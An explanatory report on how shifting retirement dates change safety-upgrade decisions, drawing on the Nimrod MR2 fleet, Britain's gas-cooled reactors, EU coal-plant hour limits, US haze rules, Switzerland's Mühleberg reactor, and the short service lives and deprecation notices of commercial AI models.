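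**Requiring interim measures** gives people some protection straight away. The interim measure in the table breaks even after two and a half years, so the operator would have to fit it even for a single three-year extension. The NRC staff considered a similar approach for containment vents, which was to require sturdier vents at once for some early benefit while the agency worked out the details of a more complete strategy.

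An interim measure can, however, make the full upgrade easier to refuse. Once it has removed 40% of the risk, the full system would prevent £18,000 of harm a year instead of £30,000. If the full system still costs £1 million, its break-even life rises from 6.7 years to 11.1, and the chance of another extension must exceed 73% instead of 55% before the operator has to fit it. The regulator could avoid this by deciding on the full system first and accepting the interim measure only until the operator installs the full system.

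The remedies work best together. An operator that accepts a binding closure date could use that date in its calculation. Any other operator would have to use the expected operating life and revise it at every extension. Both would have to install any interim measure that passes the test over the time they have left.

A regulator could also let the operator put off fitting the full system if it undertakes to have it working before any extension begins. This is a less drastic commitment than closure. If the plant closes on time, the undertaking costs nothing. If it runs for 12 years, people have the system for nine of them. In the worst case, the owner extends once, for three years, and then closes, having spent £1 million to prevent £90,000 of harm. But that owner would have known the cost when it decided to extend, and could have closed instead.

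## What happened to upgrades when retirement dates kept moving?

Records of operators refusing upgrades because of a short remaining life are hard to find. In the clearest British example, the Ministry of Defence (MoD) decided not to fit a leak-warning system to the Royal Air Force's Nimrod MR2 fleet, partly because the aircraft were due to retire soon, although it had already postponed their retirement by several years. EDF has postponed the closure of Britain's advanced gas-cooled reactors by even longer, but reports of its decisions contain no example of an upgrade it rejected because of an earlier closing date.

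### How the Nimrod's retirement date moved

The Nimrod MR2 was a maritime patrol aircraft that the RAF also used in Afghanistan and Iraq. In September 2006 one, XV230, caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board (AIN, *Nimrod MRA.4 not in service till 2010*, 2008). Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister, investigated the wider causes for the government in *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

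In 1998 the Nimrods were nearly 30 years old, and the MoD planned to retire the MR2 in 2006. Its replacement, the MRA4, was a substantially rebuilt Nimrod with new engines. Each delay to the MRA4 kept the old aircraft flying longer. Most of the dates below come from the chapter *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)* in Haddon-Cave's review (2009).

| Date of the plan | When the MoD expected the MRA4 | Effect on the MR2 |
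|---|---|---|
| 1999 to early 2003 | March 2005 | Retirement in 2006 |
| February 2003 | March 2009 | Retirement postponed |
| By 2008 | 2010 | Retirement in the early 2010s |
| After the 2009 review | 2012 | Retirement brought forward, leaving a gap of at least two years |

The last change brought the fleet's retirement forward. The defence secretary, Bob Ainsworth, said he did this purely to save money, and not because of the review, according to World of Aviation.

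The 2006 date may itself have been a postponement. In June 2007 the Sunday Times described a Nimrod as already ten years past its out-of-service date. Tappers Dad (2007) copied the article to the pilots' forum PPRuNe in *Nimrod Information*. Haddon-Cave had the MoD's records and is the better authority on the 1998 plan, but a case summary by the Society of Petroleum Engineers (SPE) also refers to "repeated out-of-service date extensions".

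### The warning system that the MoD refused

On 22 November 2004 ground staff found that a hot-air pipe had ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227. The escaping air, at about 230°C, had burned through cables and metal and damaged seals around the fuel tanks, according to a Scotsman article in the same forum thread, *Nimrod Information*. The crew had not known about the leak during the flight. An RAF inquiry recommended replacing the pipe on every aircraft, limiting how long such pipes stay in service, and installing a system to warn crews of hot-air leaks.

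The MoD replaced the pipes but rejected the warning system. The minister, Adam Ingram, explained why in a written parliamentary answer on 25 June 2007, reproduced in *Nimrod Information* (Da4orce, 2007). Ingram called the rupture an isolated incident. The old pipe had lasted 25 years without a fault, so the MoD expected the new ones to outlast the fleet. Fitting the warning system would be a complex modification taking several years, and the MoD did not think it practicable "considering the Out of Service Date".

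The retirement date affects this argument in two ways. The new pipes had to last only until the early 2010s, so a warning system would remove little risk in any one year. It would also protect many aircraft only briefly, because engineers would install it as each one came in for maintenance. Suppose they had started at the beginning of 2005 and taken three years to work through the fleet, which then retired at the beginning of 2010. The average aircraft would have had the system for three and a half of those five years. Under the original plan to retire in 2006, most aircraft would have left service before getting the system.

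Replacing the pipes dealt with the immediate problem, the corrosion that had caused the rupture. But this would be enough only if the rupture was isolated, and Haddon-Cave found that managers had not analysed the history of pipe failures.

Ingram also said that the ruptured pipe was the only one whose failure would have gone undetected. In *Nimrod Information*, Tappers Dad posted an extract from the inquiry report that identifies a second pipe, which had no warning system where it passed through the bomb bay. Both statements could be true if the crew would have noticed a leak from the second pipe some other way. Ingram gave no figures for cost or risk, so his answer cannot show that the cost was grossly disproportionate.

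It is also unclear when the MoD made the decision, because Ingram's answer came nine months after the loss of XV230 and did not give a date.

An RAF station commander had drawn the opposite conclusion from the postponed retirement. According to the Sunday Times, the commander wrote in August 2005 that the ageing fleet's extended service made a hot-air leak a particular concern, and that an "unexpected failure" was likely. The longer remaining life supports the commander's view, because it gave a leak more time to occur.

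### Would the warning system have saved XV230?

The system would probably not have prevented the accident. A leak detector responds to hot air escaping from a broken pipe, but an intact pipe can be hot enough to ignite fuel that drips onto it. The review concluded that a hot-air pipe had ignited the fuel on XV230, and that the fuel had most likely overflowed during air-to-air refuelling (Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*). A warning could have helped if a burst pipe had damaged a fuel coupling, but the review considered this much less likely (extract in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*).

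The same extract traces the danger to three design decisions. Manufacturers fitted the first hot-air pipe in about 1969, added a cooling system that used hot air in about 1979, and installed permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989. The last two were modifications to an existing aircraft, though not for safety. They show why an operator has to check whether a retrofit creates a new hazard.

A fire-suppression system would have been more useful than a leak detector because it could have acted wherever the fuel came from. In a speech to the Nuclear Industry Association, Haddon-Cave (2017) said the crew could not reach the fire and no automatic system covered that part of the aircraft. Ingram's answer was only about leak detection, so it is not evidence that the MoD refused a suppression system because of the retirement date.

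The RAF also had a quicker way to reduce the risk. After the accident, it turned off possible ignition sources where it could, including the hot-air pipe, and inspected the surrounding areas more often, according to an MoD statement on WiredGov (2007). It also suspended air-to-air refuelling. These measures may have limited what the aircraft could do, but they took effect at once and needed no large purchase that only years of further service could justify. A short remaining life would therefore have been a poor reason to refuse them after the 2004 rupture.

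The postponed retirement may not have been why XV230 was flying that day either. The fleet was originally due to retire in 2006, in a month not specified in the review's surviving accounts, and the accident happened that September. But the postponement certainly exposed later crews to the design flaws for longer.

### Did approaching retirement discourage other upgrades?

Haddon-Cave mainly blames budget cuts and constant reorganisation for the decline in safety management. From 2000 the MoD's logistics organisation tried to cut its costs by 20% over five years. A team reviewing the Nimrod in 1998 had already warned that the force had too few people for its workload, but critics within the MoD dismissed this as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment".

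The later retirement date added to the work of the people managing the Nimrod fleet, who also had to find savings and support two wars. An overstretched team may fail to identify a hazard, which is a different problem from refusing an upgrade because retirement is close. The Nimrod's safety case missed the risks that led to the loss of XV230.

The MoD also took a narrow view of what the extra years would require. Its first audit of the effects of ageing on the Nimrod, in 1993, and its 2003 review of that audit covered only the aircraft's structure. It added systems in September 2006, too late to help XV230. General Sir Sam Cowan, who ran the logistics organisation until August 2002, told the Nimrod Review that he assumed somebody had started work "at the appropriate point" on keeping the fleet in service for longer.

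The Nimrod is therefore one documented case in which the MoD refused to fit a system partly because of remaining life, in a fleet whose retirement it had repeatedly postponed. These accounts do not show that the MoD rejected the system again at each postponement. Ingram described the matter as closed in 2007, and none of the accounts reports that the MoD later reopened it or fitted the system.

### What military rules now require

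According to a December 2009 statement, the MoD accepted 80 of the 84 recommendations in the *Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), including an independent airworthiness authority. Until then the MoD had largely overseen the safety of its own aircraft, so no independent military regulator could have told it to reconsider the warning system.

The Military Aviation Authority (MAA) now has a rule, *RA 5725*, for aircraft that stay in service beyond their agreed retirement date. The MAA first published it in December 2014 and last revised it in November 2023, according to *Regulatory Article (RA) 5725* (2014). It was still current in May 2026, when the MAA listed it in *Type Airworthiness Engineering (TAE) 5000 Series Regulatory Articles* (2026).

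Under the rule, the official responsible for an aircraft type's airworthiness must develop a programme to support the extension. The official should re-examine earlier decisions, "paying particular attention" to safety modifications left out on cost-benefit grounds, and, where appropriate, start a review of the related ALARP decisions. Someone independent of the team managing the aircraft should evaluate the evidence for the extension.

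If this rule had applied to the Nimrod, the MoD would have been expected to reconsider any earlier refusal of the warning system when it postponed the aircraft's retirement. The rule is more specific than the civil guidance from HSE and ONR because it identifies rejected safety modifications as something to review at every extension.

The extension programme is compulsory, but the review of rejected modifications is a "should" in the MAA's "acceptable means of compliance", so an official could presumably satisfy the rule in another way. The rule also does not require a forecast beyond the new retirement date, so modifications could still be refused repeatedly over a series of short extensions.

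The official should consider an extension as early as possible, and at least 12 months before the current retirement date. Twelve months may not be enough for a modification like the Nimrod warning system. If engineers needed three years to equip a fleet and started 12 months before the old retirement date, two-thirds of the aircraft would enter the extension without the system.

A separate MAA rule, *RA 5724*, applies when an aircraft will exceed its certified life, such as its permitted number of flying hours or landings. Officials should consider that possibility at least ten years before the original retirement date, and every year after that. They should treat a confirmed extension as a major design change and apply to the MAA. But RA 5724 is about whether the aircraft's parts will last, and it doesn't include RA 5725's instruction to revisit rejected safety modifications. Because RA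 5725 doesn't require an application to the MAA, an aircraft with plenty of permitted flying hours left could stay in service longer without the earlier planning set out in RA 5724.

### How the reactors' closing dates moved

Britain's four remaining advanced gas-cooled reactor stations have generated electricity since the 1980s. EDF operates them, and the energy company Centrica owns a 20% share. The original dates in the table come from a Guardian article reposted in nuclear-news' *Sizewell B nuclear power plant granted a 20-year life extension* (2026), and the latest change comes from World Nuclear News' *EDF extends life of UK's Heysham 1 and Hartlepool* (2026).

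| Station | Original closing date | Date before the July 2026 decision | Date in late 2026 | Total postponement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heysham 1 | 2008 | March 2028 | March 2030 | About 22 years |
| Hartlepool | 2008 | March 2028 | March 2030 | About 22 years |
| Heysham 2 | 2018 | March 2030 | March 2030 | About 12 years |
| Torness | 2018 | March 2030 | March 2030 | About 12 years |

These postponements came in stages. The BBC called the July 2026 decision the latest of multiple extensions (reposted in nuclear-news, *UK's old nuclear reactors to be kept going*, 2026). Torness had an intermediate retirement date of 2028 before EDF moved it to 2030.

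The retirement dates for Heysham 2 and Torness could change again. EDF has said that they remain "under review", according to a Telegraph article in nuclear-news' *Two ageing nuclear power stations will stay operational until 2030* (2026). In November 2026 Norman Hampshire, the leader of East Lothian Council, suggested that Torness might run until 2032 or 2034, but this was not an EDF decision (nuclear-news' *Torness could keep generating power for years beyond 2030* (2026)). Because EDF can still change the date, March 2030 is not the irrevocably fixed end of life that ONR's guide requires.

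Even a two-year extension can change a retrofit judgment. On 22 July 2026, EDF announced an extension that raised Heysham 1's remaining operating life from about 20 months to about 44. The benefit of any safety measure that EDF could have fitted immediately became 2.2 times as large. A measure that would have cost 15 times its benefit under the old date would have cost 6.8 times its benefit under the new one. With a disproportion factor of 10, EDF could have refused that measure before the announcement but not after it.

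Over longer periods the error can be much larger. Someone considering an upgrade for Heysham 1 in 2005 would have counted three years of protection based on the original closing date, but under the present plan the upgrade would protect people for 25 years.

### Graphite ageing and the cost of upgrades

The condition of the graphite core partly determines how long each reactor can run. Graphite can crack as it ages, and the cracks could block the control rods that operators drop into the core to shut the reactor down. According to the Telegraph article in nuclear-news, EDF may keep a reactor running only if it can satisfy regulators that cracks will not block the rods and that the reactor would shut down even in a once-in-10,000-years earthquake.

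Graphite ageing raises the question of whether the reactor is safe enough to run at all, which a short remaining life does not resolve. In a retrofit judgment, graphite ageing matters mainly because it helps set the number of years used in the calculation.

EDF's review before the July 2026 decision covered the boilers, the supply chain and workforce planning as well as the cores. The cores had passed enough inspections for EDF to choose a later retirement date, so an earlier forecast based on their condition could have been made in good faith and still have underestimated the remaining life.

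The two arguments can overlap. For example, an additional way to shut down a reactor would be an upgrade that also reduced the danger from cracked graphite. If EDF needed it to prove that the reactor could shut down safely, its cost would not justify operating the reactor without it.

### What happened to the reactor upgrades?

The reports of EDF's decisions do not identify any safety improvement that it considered, made or refused because of a closing date, or describe ONR reopening an earlier refusal. The reactors are therefore good evidence that announced closing dates can be poor forecasts, but not that EDF used those dates to avoid upgrades. Evidence of that would have to come from EDF's safety reviews and ONR's assessments of them.

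Centrica's statement to investors, *Further life extensions for nuclear power stations*, comes closest to describing what happened to upgrades. It reports that the July 2026 extensions needed "no material upfront capital investment". This suggests that EDF did not have to buy an expensive new system before extending the stations' lives. But EDF may have upgraded the stations earlier, or may be paying for smaller improvements from its normal maintenance budget.

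By contrast, EDF agreed terms with the government in July 2026 to run Sizewell B, a newer reactor of a different type, until 2055 instead of 2035. EDF will spend £800 million on refurbishment over 15 years, according to World Nuclear News' *Sizewell B lifetime extension terms agreed to 2055* (2026). The work includes new monitoring systems and replacement pipes, valves and pumps.

Sizewell B has about eight times as many years left as Heysham 1, so the same annual safety benefit would justify about eight times as much spending. However, much of Sizewell B's refurbishment replaces old equipment and is not a safety upgrade. The government has also guaranteed a price for the station's electricity from 2035, which makes the work easier to finance. The difference in spending therefore does not show that EDF neglected the older stations.

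Still, Heysham 1 and Hartlepool have each had their closure postponed by 22 years in total, slightly longer than the 20 extra years EDF is planning for Sizewell B. EDF is planning for those 20 years together, whereas each earlier decision about the older stations covered only part of the 22.

A short extension can also fall between ten-yearly safety reviews, and it can keep a plant running for longer than its temporary equipment was meant to be used. The review of guidance for ONR gives the example of equipment installed for five years because a plant is close to its claimed end of life. If an operator had installed such equipment in 2023 for a plant due to close in 2028, the equipment would need to be reassessed or replaced before the operator could run the plant until 2030.

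### Why the known cases are a biased sample

The Nimrod refusal became widely known because an MP, Ian Liddell-Grainger, asked about the rupture on XV227 after 14 people had died on XV230. Without that accident, there might have been no parliamentary question and no review. Operators that refuse an upgrade and close on time attract much less attention, as do those that postpone closure and fit the upgrade.

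Accident investigations can be a misleading sample of refused upgrades. Suppose operators refuse upgrades at 1,000 plants, of which 900 close three years later as planned and 100 stay open for 15 years. If each plant has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious accident each year, the expected number of accidents is about 2.7 at the plants that close on time and 1.5 at the others. The plants that close late would then account for 36% of the accidents but only 10% of the refusals.

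Part of this difference reflects a real danger, because the plants that stay open are exposed to the risk for five times as long. But someone who studied only accidents would greatly overestimate how often operators postpone closure after refusing an upgrade. They would also miss nearly all the refusals, because more than 99% of the plants would have no accident.

Regulators learn from the same biased sample. ONR's *Safety cases*, a guide for its inspectors, has an appendix on the failings of the Nimrod safety case. The lessons may be sound, but a single accident cannot show how common those failings are. The reviews the MAA expects at each extension could provide better evidence, because they should cover rejected safety modifications on every aircraft type kept in service longer, whether or not it has had an accident. If the MoD published how many rejections were reviewed and how many were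 reversed, outsiders could begin to judge how often a later retirement date leads to an upgrade.

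## How have other rules made a closing date binding?

The MoD and EDF could keep the Nimrods and Britain's older reactors in service by postponing their closing dates. In other cases, authorities have excused old plants from upgrades in return for a firmer commitment to close. The European Union gave coal stations a fixed number of operating hours, and most of the British stations that accepted this limit used up their hours and closed well before the final deadline. US air-quality guidelines let a plant's short remaining life affect decisions about upgrades only if the authorities can enforce the closure, although a federal emergency order can override the closing date. The Swiss nuclear regulator let the Mühleberg reactor run without two major upgrades until it closed in 2019, but required cheaper measures in their place.

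The European and US rules deal with air pollution, not ALARP. They show how to make a closing date binding, but they don't show how much a British court would require an operator to spend.

### European limits on operating hours

The European Union's *Directive 2001/80/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2001) limited the sulphur dioxide, nitrogen oxides and dust that large combustion plants could emit. According to the UK government's *Running hours during winter 2012/13 for plants opted-out* (2013), the operator of a plant licensed before July 1987 could fit equipment to clean the flue gas and meet the new limits, close the plant before 2008, or opt out.

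Under Article 4(4) of the directive, an operator that wanted to opt out had to promise in writing, by 30 June 2004, to run the plant for no more than 20,000 hours from 1 January 2008 and to stop by 31 December 2015. Each year it had to report how many hours it had used and how many remained.

Those eight years contain about 70,000 hours, so an opted-out plant could run 29% of the time. If it ran continuously, it would use up its ration in about two years and three months. A closing date of December 2015 without a ration would have allowed three and a half times as much running, with pollution rising roughly in proportion. The ration also let operators save their hours for winter, when electricity is more valuable.

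According to the UK Parliament's *Electricity generating plant which has opted out of the Large Combustion Plants* (2008), an hour counted against the ration whether part or all of the plant was running. The ration therefore measured pollution only roughly, and operators had a reason to run at full power whenever they ran.

Limiting a plant's operating hours works when the plant does harm only while it runs, as a boiler does through its emissions. But a tank of toxic gas can leak at any time. For a plant with such a tank, halving the operating hours might hardly reduce the risk, so a closing date would be a better limit.

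Six of the 17 coal stations operating in Great Britain at the start of 2012 had opted out, as had three oil stations. The table shows what happened to the coal stations, based on the 2013 figures and the UK government's *Large Combustion Plant Directive (LCPD)* (2015).

| Coal station | Closed | Hours left |
|---|---|---|
| Kingsnorth | December 2012 | None |
| Cockenzie | March 2013 | None |
| Didcot A | March 2013 | None |
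| Tilbury | August 2013 | 11–13% in March 2013 |
| Ferrybridge, opted-out units | April 2014 | None |
| Ironbridge | One unit in February 2014, after a fire; the other still open in September 2015 | 11% in June 2015 |

Kingsnorth closed three years before the final deadline. In late 2015, Ironbridge was the only station still affected by the deadline, and it had to close by the end of that year even if it had operating hours left.

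Tilbury and Ironbridge had to close even though their owners had paid to convert them from coal to biomass. The government described biomass as producing almost no carbon dioxide, but the commitment to close still applied because the directive covered other pollutants.

Britain generated 8% more electricity from coal in the winter of 2012/13 despite the closures. The UK government attributed the increase to stations that had opted in to the emission limits. The oil stations had accepted a smaller allowance of 10,000 hours in return for simpler monitoring, but they had little need for the exemption and closed with about 90% of those hours unused. At least two of them closed for economic reasons.

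### Could an operator get a second ration?

The European Union's Industrial Emissions Directive, which replaced the earlier rules in 2016, offered a new exemption with a limit on operating hours. An operator that made a written declaration by 1 January 2014 could run a plant for up to 17,500 hours between 1 January 2016 and 31 December 2023, about a quarter of the time. The plant still had to meet the emission limits already in its permit.

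A plant that had used the first exemption could not use the second. Without that condition, an operator could have avoided the upgrade for 16 years by using both exemptions in a row, much like the chemical plant with repeated three-year extensions.

Operators could not raise their own limits on operating hours, but the new directive set higher limits for plants that lawmakers considered special cases. Certain very large, old plants burning poor-quality local fuel could run for 32,000 hours, or 46% of the period. Plants that supplied much of the electricity on a small isolated system had a separate limit of 18,000 hours, starting in 2020.

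Seven of the 12 coal stations due to be operating in Great Britain at the start of 2016 had opted for the second ration. The UK government noted that they could still withdraw until 1 January 2016. This did little harm, because a station that withdrew before the exemption began had not yet benefited from it.

The second ration may also have been less final than the first. The UK government wrote that a plant would have to close when its hours or the period ran out. But World Coal's *RWE npower to close UK coal plants* reported that an operator could instead keep a plant open by obtaining a new permit and meeting the standards for new plants, which would require the upgrade it had avoided.

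A yearly limit on hours, by contrast, reduces the annual harm but does not bring closure any closer. Some plants that joined a transitional scheme could choose, after 2020, to run for no more than 1,500 hours a year instead of meeting the full limits. Such a plant would take almost 12 years to run for 17,500 hours, and could then continue operating.

### Enforceable retirement in US air rules

The US regional haze programme aims to restore clear views in national parks and wilderness areas. Federal regulations (eCFR) require a state to consider the "remaining useful life" of any plant that its visibility goals could affect when it sets those goals. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) also has guidelines for deciding which pollution controls an older plant must install, known as best available retrofit technology.

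Under these guidelines, which are also in the eCFR, a short remaining life raises the yearly cost of the controls. Suppose equipment costs $100 million and removes 5,000 tons of pollution a year. Ignoring interest, that is $1,000 per ton if the cost is spread over 20 years. If the plant will close after five years, the cost rises to $4,000 per ton, which the state may consider too much. If the plant will clearly outlast the period over which analysts normally spread the cost, its remaining life makes essentially no difference. British analysts get a similar result for plants with a short remaining life by counting fewer years of benefit.

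The EPA counts remaining life from the date the controls would start working to the date the plant permanently stops operating. If that closing date affects the decision, an enforceable federal or state restriction should prevent the plant from running past it. An operator does not have to bind itself to a date that does not affect the decision.

The EPA applies the same principle to other forecasts. If an operator expects to run its plant for fewer hours, and this would decide which controls it needs, the state must turn the forecast into an enforceable limit. Otherwise, the state must assume the plant will keep operating as it has in the past. ONR's guide has no such default. Under a similar British rule, an operator could count an early closure in its favour only if it committed to closing.

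Some operators intend to close but want the option of staying open if the market improves. For these operators, the EPA allows a state to include the stricter emission limit in its plan but have it take effect only if the plant is still running five years after the EPA approves the plan. Each day the plant then runs without the controls is a violation.

Like the undertaking suggested for the chemical plant, this means the owner doesn't have to predict the market, and the state doesn't have to guess whether the owner is sincere. But the operator has to plan ahead, because the controls may take years to build.

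The five-year limit also gives operators a reason to commit to a closing date. Suppose a plant will probably close in eight years. If its owner doesn't make a binding commitment, the plant has to have the controls by year five. If the owner accepts an enforceable closure in year eight, controls fitted in year five would work for only three years, and the state might decide that they cost too much.

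The guidelines are more lenient than ALARP in one respect. In unusual circumstances, a state may consider whether the cost of the controls would threaten the plant's survival, whereas ONR does not consider an operator's ability to pay.

### When the federal government keeps a plant open

An emergency order may override an enforceable closing date. In 2025 the US Department of Energy began using section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act to keep coal plants available past their planned retirement. One order, in December 2025, covered Unit 1 of the Craig plant in Colorado shortly before the unit was due to close. Its owners had accepted the closing date under Colorado's regional haze plan, and so did not have to install an expensive system to remove nitrogen oxides.

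Under the Act, an operator that does what such an order requires does not violate environmental law, so the daily violations in the EPA's guidelines would not deter it from obeying. An order that conflicts with environmental law can last no more than 90 days, but the department can renew it. In principle, repeated renewals could let a plant run for years without the upgrade it was excused from because of its closing date.

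A plant that the government orders to stay open pollutes as much as one whose operator chooses to keep it open, even though the operator is not to blame for the order and may not want it. A state could specify in advance cheaper controls that the plant must use if it has to run past its closing date, though a federal order might override those too.

### The Mühleberg shutdown

Mühleberg was a single-reactor nuclear station in Switzerland that had operated commercially since 1972. In March 2013 the Federal Supreme Court overturned a lower court's decision to end the station's licence that June, which left the licence with no time limit (ENSI (2013)). The Swiss Federal Nuclear Safety Inspectorate (ENSI) then had to ensure, through continuing supervision, that the owner, BKW, made any necessary upgrades.

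ENSI wanted two major upgrades by the end of the 2017 maintenance shutdown if the reactor was to run for the long term. One was a stronger support for the core shroud, a steel cylinder around the reactor core that had cracks in its welds. Four tie rods held the shroud together, and all four had to work if a weld broke completely, so ENSI wanted a design that would still hold if one rod failed. The other was a programme called DIWANAS, which would provide cooling water from a source other than the river Aare, a new cooling system for the spent-fuel pool, and a separate system to remove heat from the reactor.

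In October 2013 ENSI drafted an order that gave BKW until the end of the year either to commit to investing in long-term operation or to declare that the reactor would close before the end of 2022. BKW's board decided that it would close in 2019. BKW later said that investment in long-term operation would not have paid off (*Medienkonferenz Stilllegung KKM*, 2016).

BKW argued that its decision made both upgrades unjustified because they would serve only two years of power production. ENSI agreed to reconsider them, but BKW could run the reactor beyond 2017 without them only if it showed how it would still achieve a sufficient safety gain for the time remaining. ENSI kept most of its other requirements, including the replacement of safety cables that lacked design records.

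The table shows what replaced the original upgrades, as ENSI (2015) describes in its conditions for operation until the end of 2019.

| Upgrade for long-term operation | What ENSI accepted for operation until 2019 |
|---|---|
| Stronger support for the core shroud | Crack inspections every year, with limits that the shroud had to meet before the reactor could restart |
| Groundwater supply independent of the Aare | A supply from a hilltop reservoir, with connections for mobile pumps, and a nearby dam strengthened against earthquakes |
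| New cooling system for the spent-fuel pool | Emergency cooling by the end of 2016, converted to a full safety system by the end of 2020 |
| Separate system to remove heat from the reactor | Emergency water injection by the 2016 maintenance shutdown, and better protection against fire and flooding |

The replacements were not equivalent to the originals. The emergency injection system could keep water in the reactor, for example, but operators would have to release the heat through the existing containment venting system. Inspections could detect growing cracks but could not hold the shroud together if a weld failed. In 2015 the longest crack running across a weld measured 99 millimetres; the limit was 320 millimetres for cracks that went through the wall. ENSI saw no sign that the cracks would reach its limits before the end of 2019.

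BKW still had to finish the pool cooling system after the reactor closed because spent fuel stays hot. BKW wanted to set the deadline in the separate process for closing the plant, but ENSI kept the requirement and allowed only three extra months. Pool cooling protects people until the last fuel leaves the pool, which can be years after the reactor stops, so remaining operating life understates how long some safety measures are useful.

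Delay also reduced the value of the groundwater supply. BKW planned to have it working by the end of 2015, giving four years of protection before closure. Then a federal department decided that the project needed a full permit, which pushed the expected date to mid-2017 and cut the protection to two and a half years. ENSI responded by demanding two quicker measures, including a simpler alternative water supply by 2015.

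### Did the replacement measures reduce the risk enough?

ENSI concluded that they did, given the time left. Switzerland's Federal Nuclear Safety Commission, an advisory body, did not object to operation until the end of 2019 if BKW met ENSI's conditions, but it doubted the risk comparison behind ENSI's conclusion. Strengthening the dam accounted for by far the largest reduction in the estimated frequency of core damage, and the commission thought the other replacements added little.

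The commission also objected to comparing a package that included the dam with DIWANAS, which did not. ENSI replied that the dam had never been part of DIWANAS, and that it did not base its judgement on the probabilities alone.

The commission's criticism is persuasive, particularly because BKW had applied to strengthen the dam in July 2012, more than a year before it chose the 2019 closing date, and would probably have done the work anyway. A fair comparison would include the stronger dam on both sides and measure how much safety BKW gave up by replacing DIWANAS with the other measures. ENSI's replacements may still have been reasonable for two years of operation, but including the dam makes them look better than they were.

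### Which device binds an operator most firmly?

| Device | Who can undo it | If the operator keeps running | What the authorities accept meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| European hours ration | Lawmakers | It loses the exemption and breaches the emission limits | Pollution above the new limits for up to 20,000 or 17,500 hours |
| Enforceable US closure | The authorities that imposed it, or a federal emergency order | It violates the restriction | Pollution without the stricter controls until closure |
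| Conditional US upgrade | The authorities that imposed it, or a federal emergency order | It must have the controls working, or violates the limit every day | Pollution without the stricter controls for up to five years |
| Mühleberg's closing date | BKW, at least at first | ENSI has to reconsider the missing upgrades | About two years without the original upgrades, but with cheaper measures |

The first European ration comes closest to the "irrevocably fixed" end of life that ONR wants. After June 2004, operators could no longer opt in or out, and those that had opted out could not get a second exemption.

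Mühleberg's date would probably have failed ONR's test in 2013, because it rested on a board decision and the licence had no time limit. But BKW applied in December 2015 to decommission the station and permanently shut down the reactor on 20 December 2019, according to ENSI's *Aufsichtsbericht 2019* (2020). A company can therefore keep to a date that isn't legally binding, though we can't tell from one reactor how often companies do.

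ENSI also limited the safety risk if BKW decided not to close the reactor on time. It had accepted operation without the original upgrades only until the end of 2019 and still treated them as the safety standard to aim for, so BKW would have had to argue its case again to continue. By then the reactor should also have had its alternative water supply and emergency injection system. The European directive, by contrast, did not require an opted-out coal station to fit any new equipment while it used up its permitted operating hours.

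## How long does an AI model stay in service, and who decides?

An AI model that customers use over the internet usually stays in service for 1 to 2.5 years, compared with decades for the reactors, platforms and aircraft described so far. In 2026 Google withdrew two models after less than five months. The developer normally chooses the end date and can move it, but nobody can end the use of a model once its developer has published it for anyone to download.

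### Release and retirement dates

The table covers three American developers: Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Google (Gemini). The end date is when the developer stopped, or plans to stop, offering the model through its API (application programming interface), which customers' own software uses to connect to the model. The dates come from Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, OpenAI's list of retiring models, and Google's release notes and table of model versions. The end date for Gemini 2.5 Pro is from Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which copies Google's announcements.

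| Model | Released | End of API access | Months in service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 3 | 7 March 2024 | 20 April 2026 | 25 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 14 May 2025 | 15 June 2026 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | 5 August 2026 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | 30 November 2026 | 14 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024 version) | 6 August 2024 | 14 January 2027 (planned) | 29 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | 14 January 2027 (planned) | 21 |
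| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 11 December 2026 (planned) | 20 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 11 December 2026 (planned) | 16 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 5 February 2025 | 1 June 2026 | 16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17 June 2025 | 1 December 2026 | 17 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 19 May 2026 | 8 October 2026 | 5 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 13 August 2026 | 8 October 2026 | 2 |

For Anthropic and OpenAI models, the table uses the date in the version's name as the release date, which can be about a week before the public release. The median service life is 16 months. Models probably last longer than the table suggests, because it leaves out those with no end date yet. For example, Google released Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in July 2025 and was still offering it in December 2026.

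The shortest service lives are recent. Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August 2026, released Gemini 3.8 Flash less than three weeks later, and withdrew 3.7 Flash in October. On 13 October it released Gemini 4 Argon, which it called its most capable model. Google will redirect requests for Argon to a newer model from 15 December, after about two months of service.

Anthropic says it retires models to free capacity for new ones. Every model in service uses computer chips that could run its successor, so a developer has a reason to withdraw an old model even if customers still want it.

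### How much notice do developers give?

| Developer | Promised notice | Notice given in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | At least 60 days for publicly released models | 61 days for Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| OpenAI | At least six months for generally available models, three months for specialised versions, and as little as two weeks for previews | Six months for GPT-5 and o3; three months for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 |
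| Google | No stated minimum; it announces the date once the next stable version is out | 29 days for Gemini 2.5 Pro; two weeks for Gemini 4 Argon |

OpenAI reserves the right to retire models on shorter notice if safety or legal compliance requires it. It does not explain why it gave only half the notice for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 that it promises for generally available models.

These notice periods give customers time to switch. They also limit how far ahead someone deciding whether to add a safeguard can know a model's end date. An Anthropic model may have a firm end date for only the last two months of its service, and before that its remaining life has to be estimated.

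### Three events that are easy to confuse

A newer AI model may come out months before the old one leaves an app, and API access to the old one may last months longer. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.6 in February 2026, less than five months after Claude Sonnet 4.5. Hong reports in *Anthropic Has Been Interviewing Its Models Before Retiring Them* that Sonnet 4.5 was due to leave the model menu on claude.ai, Anthropic's app, on 15 May. API access lasted until 30 November. Sonnet 4.5's life was about five months, seven and a half months or 14 months, depending on which event counts as the end.

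The end date to use when deciding on a retrofit depends on where the safeguard would go. A warning message in the app is useful only while the app offers the model. A filter that checks every request to the model can protect people until API access ends. The successor's release date is too early in both cases, because people keep using the old model after that.

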